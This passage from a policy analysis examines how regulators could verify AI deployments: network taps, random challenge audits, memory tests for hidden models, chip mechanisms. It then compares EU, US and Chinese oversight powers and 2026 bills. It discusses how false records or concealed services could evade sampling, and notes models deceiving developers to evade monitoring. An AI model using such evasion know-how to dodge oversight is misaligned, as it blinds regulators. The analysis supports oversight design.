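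The regulator could later pick fingerprints at random and challenge the company to produce the data behind them. The company would load the data into sealed computers inside the data centre. These would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, rerun the model to check that it gave the recorded answer, and screen the request for forbidden uses. If the company couldn't produce matching data, it would fail the challenge. Because it couldn't predict which records the regulator would pick, it would need false records that could pass every check to hide a service.

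Cankaya suggests two further checks for work that the taps miss. The regulator could fill the chips' memory with random data and demand pieces of it back at high speed, which would show that no room was left for a hidden model. It could also compare the recorded work with what the chips can do.

Parts of this system already exist, but nobody has built all of it. Stock exchanges and telecoms companies use ordinary network taps, and Cankaya has shown with one small model that a computer can reproduce another machine's calculations exactly. The special taps still need engineering tests, and nobody has demonstrated a memory test that can tell one server from its neighbour. The models that would screen requests may also be open to manipulation. The design is for a treaty between rival states such as the United States and China. They wouldn't trust each other's chips, so it calls for duplicate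 computers and constant physical monitoring, though a national regulator might manage with less.

Random challenges are also a weak way to find one hospital in a huge volume of traffic. In Cankaya's example, a company with 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day and uses 100 of the GPUs to prove a random sample of about 11,000. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly 5 million requests. Thirty such days in a row would lower the limit to roughly 160,000 a day, more than double Eastmere's traffic. A treaty inspector looking for a secret mass deployment might accept that limit, but a health regulator would have to direct its samples at medical requests and depend on the company to label them honestly.

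Chips could do some of the checking. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report their location or which deployments they have run, and chips that would stop working without a valid licence. These are research proposals, and they depend on chips that a determined owner can't tamper with. A licensed chip could run medical diagnosis as easily as translation, so the regulator would still have to check what it was used for.

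Until something better exists, the regulator should require senior managers at both companies to sign a complete list of deployments, including internal ones, and treat any omission as a breach. An inspector who found an undeclared clinic wouldn't have to prove that the clinic had harmed anyone. Staff should be able to see the list too, so that a pharmacist or engineer who knows of an unlisted deployment could report it without having to judge whether the use is lawful.

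## What can regulators demand today?

Eastmere's regulator would need legal powers to carry out most of these checks. It would have to be able to obtain Halden's test results, find out who uses H-7, inspect the system and stop an unapproved use. As of December 2026, no major jurisdiction gives its regulators all four powers over AI in general.

| | See unpublished evaluations? | Demand deployment information? | Inspect the system? | Stop an unapproved use? |
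|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for general-purpose models | In part; the main register is delayed | Yes, for general-purpose models | Only banned uses, until late 2027 |
| US federal government | Only if the developer agrees | No general power | Only if the developer agrees | Only under laws for particular fields, such as medical devices |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Mostly summaries | Intended uses, but not customers | No | No |
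| China | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes, for services open to the public | Can suspend a service, but has no general list of approved uses |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI systems according to their intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. An annex lists high-risk purposes in eight areas. These purposes include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

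Anyone who sells a system for a listed purpose must manage its risks, test it against that purpose, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. For most listed purposes, the seller assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. No official has to approve the system first, but police need authorisation each time they use live facial recognition.

Deployers have to follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Article 25 covers deployers who change a system's purpose. Suppose Eastmere were in Vienna and began using a product for translating leaflets to rank emergency patients by urgency. Translation isn't a high-risk purpose but triage is, so Eastmere would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The company that sold the product would have to give Eastmere the information and technical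 access it needed, unless the seller had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

This resembles how an approved-use licence treats a new use, but Eastmere could complete the assessment itself and start ranking patients without anyone's permission. If it moved the translator to another unlisted purpose, such as summarising board minutes, Article 25 wouldn't apply.

The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems. Before selling a system, the provider must enter its name, its intended purpose, a short description of how it works, the countries where it is available and, in most cases, the instructions for use. Entries for policing and migration go in a section that only authorities can read. Public bodies must register the high-risk systems they use, but private companies do not have to. A patient could therefore learn that a triage product was on sale in Austria, but not which private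 hospitals used it or how well it performed in tests.

Most of this isn't yet in force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule for several high-risk obligations. Under the timetable EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, the duties for AI used for listed purposes move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that already need safety checks move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The database depends on the same classification of systems, so regulators can't yet rely on it to find deployments. Once the duties apply, national authorities will be able to examine a provider's documents and test data, ask for source code if other checks aren't enough, and order a company to correct or withdraw a system.

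The EU already has stronger powers over general-purpose models such as H-7. Developers must keep technical documents and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. These must include evaluation results, the model's intended tasks and its acceptable-use policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. Developers of such models must also test for that risk and report serious incidents.

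Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model through an interface or with its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

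The Commission can therefore get Halden's unpublished evaluations and check them against the model. It has less power over individual uses. The standard documents describe how a developer distributes its model but don't list every customer, and the Commission would have to show that it needed a customer list to check Halden's compliance. Restricting H-7 because one clinic was misusing it could affect every hospital, bank and school that used the model properly.

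### Voluntary review in Washington

The US government mostly relies on developers' cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes as a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models. Under the order, agencies are to design a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order says the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Halden could refuse to take part and release H-7 anyway. Even if it cooperated, a pre-release review wouldn't show how a hospital used the model six months later.

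The White House added voluntary commitments on 29 September, which Trump called "morally binding", as MeriTalk reported. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before the standards exist. A company that missed the deadline would break a promise to the president, but the accord creates no legal penalty.

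The government used export law to compel a company in the June order that took Fable 5 offline. In August, a group of senators asked the administration which legal powers it would use for future restrictions, and whether they would include export controls on foreign nationals inside the United States (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Laws for particular fields give officials firmer powers, though the FDA's device rules mainly bind the seller.

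### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Several proposals in Congress would go further. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report would state the model's intended use and any general restrictions, and give the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment made under the developer's safety framework. Developers couldn't knowingly make false statements in it. They could redact the published version to protect trade secrets, safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they would have to justify each redaction and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

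This is a good model for handling withheld results because the regulator can see what the public can't. The text is less clear about audits. One clause entitles officials to a redacted copy of a developer's audit report, but the general rule on redactions appears to give the Commerce Department the full version. Congress should specify the full version, since a developer would most want to hide the auditors' criticisms.

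Larger developers would face additional duties. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor couldn't have a financial interest in the company, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework was adequate. That organisation would send its findings to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't delay or soften a bad report before officials saw it.

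Companies would still choose and pay these organisations, as the factories in Gujarat did. As a partial remedy, the bill would revoke a verification organisation's licence if models it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. That would make leniency risky, but only if somebody discovered the failure.

For Eastmere, the larger problem is that these audits cover only catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk of a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. If H-7 missed drug interactions and injured thousands of patients one at a time, the auditors would have no duty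 to look for the fault.

The bill would also forbid a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current registration. To register, the company would mainly have to give its name, address, owners and contacts. Unlike a licence for approved uses, registration would give the Commerce Department no say over which uses were acceptable. The statement of intended use in the public report would not stop anyone from using the model for something else.

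The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a dangerous model's development, deployment or internal use. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. These limits resemble those the Atlantic Council recommended after the Fable 5 order. But the Secretary couldn't use this power against an unlicensed prescription service unless it threatened a catastrophe.

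Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revision would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill.

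### Three rivals to the FRONTIER Act

Two stronger proposals appeared in the first week of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act and with a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October.

| Proposal | Before release | Who evaluates | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer publishes a report; no approval needed | Private auditors, which need a federal licence to assess the largest developers | Overridden in July text, kept in revision |
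| MONITOR Act | Government must approve the model | Independent verification organisations | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Model must meet federal standards; Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside companies | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer tests and reports; officials need a court order to block the model | Outside evaluators, who certify themselves | Many overridden |

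The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a true licensing system and face the same free-speech objections as any other. But it would license models rather than uses. Once officials approved H-7, the approval would treat a hospital using it for leaflets the same as one using it to renew prescriptions.

The SAFE AI Act draft would give the government the best view of a model. Federal evaluators would work inside companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, so Halden couldn't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model for its own staff. The draft would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions. The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, November 2026) adds mandatory incident reports and civil penalties.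 The main drawback is delay. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and Halden might release several new models in that time.

Anthropic's draft would also require safety plans, public reports on new models and incident reports. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge, who would not have to defer to officials or the evaluators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that evaluators without licences or standards would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

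Anthropic said in October that it would revise the draft's language on state laws. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a new outline that included independent testing, evaluators with employee-like access and government authority to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. The outline is much closer to the other proposals than the leaked draft was.

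Some narrower bills address deployment more directly. The American AI Security Act would make developers show the National Security Agency their deployment plans as well as their models and safety tests. The agency would normally have 30 days, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines for tracking AI agents and deciding whether their actions fall under accepted uses, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is close to a permitted-use list, except that each organisation would presumably decide which uses to accept.

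The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system to shut down after a serious incident. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach that prompted the bill began inside an OpenAI test, with an unreleased model. An undeclared system inside Halden could also fall outside the bill.

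Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies instead, through charters they would have to renew every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her proposal is a framework rather than a bill and doesn't define "AI company". Eastmere would need to know whether a hospital that built its own assistant counted as one.

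None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles the FRONTIER Act's transparency rules. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

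SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 doesn't require them to send the state an unredacted copy. California's attorney general would have to obtain it through an investigation, and might have little reason to open one if the redacted document looked complete.

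New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53, including on redactions. Companies will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states' definitions of these incidents include some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. IAPP reported that Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits.

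In both states, the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that fails to publish what the law requires or breaks its own framework. Neither law lets an official inspect H-7 routinely, demand a list of its customers or forbid a particular use.

California may soon do more. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. On 18 November he released recommendations for mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's life, and the power to order an immediate shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would need further legislation to make the main recommendations binding.

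### China's filing system

China checks more before launch than the EU or the United States, but mainly for services open to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must also file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Although this is legally a filing, officials in practice review the material and test a generative service before its public launch. A company that builds an app on a model already on the official list can usually complete a simpler registration with a local office.

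The regulator receives test results that the public doesn't see. A 2024 technical standard requires testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the test concerns forbidden content, such as incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a service could pass without anyone checking its medical advice.

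Separate rules from 2022 require providers of many algorithms to state the field they use them in, file a self-assessment, and update the filing within ten working days of a change. The regulator publishes part of each entry. The Interim Measures also require generative AI providers to publish the people, occasions and uses their service is meant for. This resembles the EU's "intended purpose", but the rule doesn't make every other use unlawful.

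Chinese officials can inspect a generative AI service. The provider must then explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. If the provider breaks the rules, officials can order it to fix the problem or suspend the service. Officials have less information about use within organisations, because the Interim Measures exempt organisations that don't offer generative AI to the public in China. If Eastmere were in China, it could probably let its staff draft discharge letters with the assistant without filing anything. It couldn't let the assistant prescribe on the patient website, because the 2022 rules for online medical care forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

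### Which regime comes nearest to a positive list?

The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to licensing AI for approved uses, though most of them don't yet apply. They require evidence for a system's stated purpose, require deployers to follow the system's instructions, and impose new duties on a deployer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Chinese officials exercise more control before launch, and the MONITOR Act would require outright approval, but both focus on the service or model rather than on each use.

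To turn the EU's rules into a positive list for health care, legislators would have to make every clinical use unlawful until a regulator approved and listed it. An official would decide based on the evidence instead of accepting the provider's own declaration. The register would have to include private hospitals and developers' internal use, and specify the model snapshot each entry covers. The regulator would also need the power to make Halden identify its health care customers, give notice of changes, and admit auditors who check for ordinary medical errors as well as catastrophes.

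An American state could probably enact much of this for hospitals without Congress. States already license medical practice, and even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left them free to regulate deployers and users. Binding Halden would be harder if it had no office in the state and sold its model through another company, but the state could withhold Eastmere's licence until Halden signed the undertaking.
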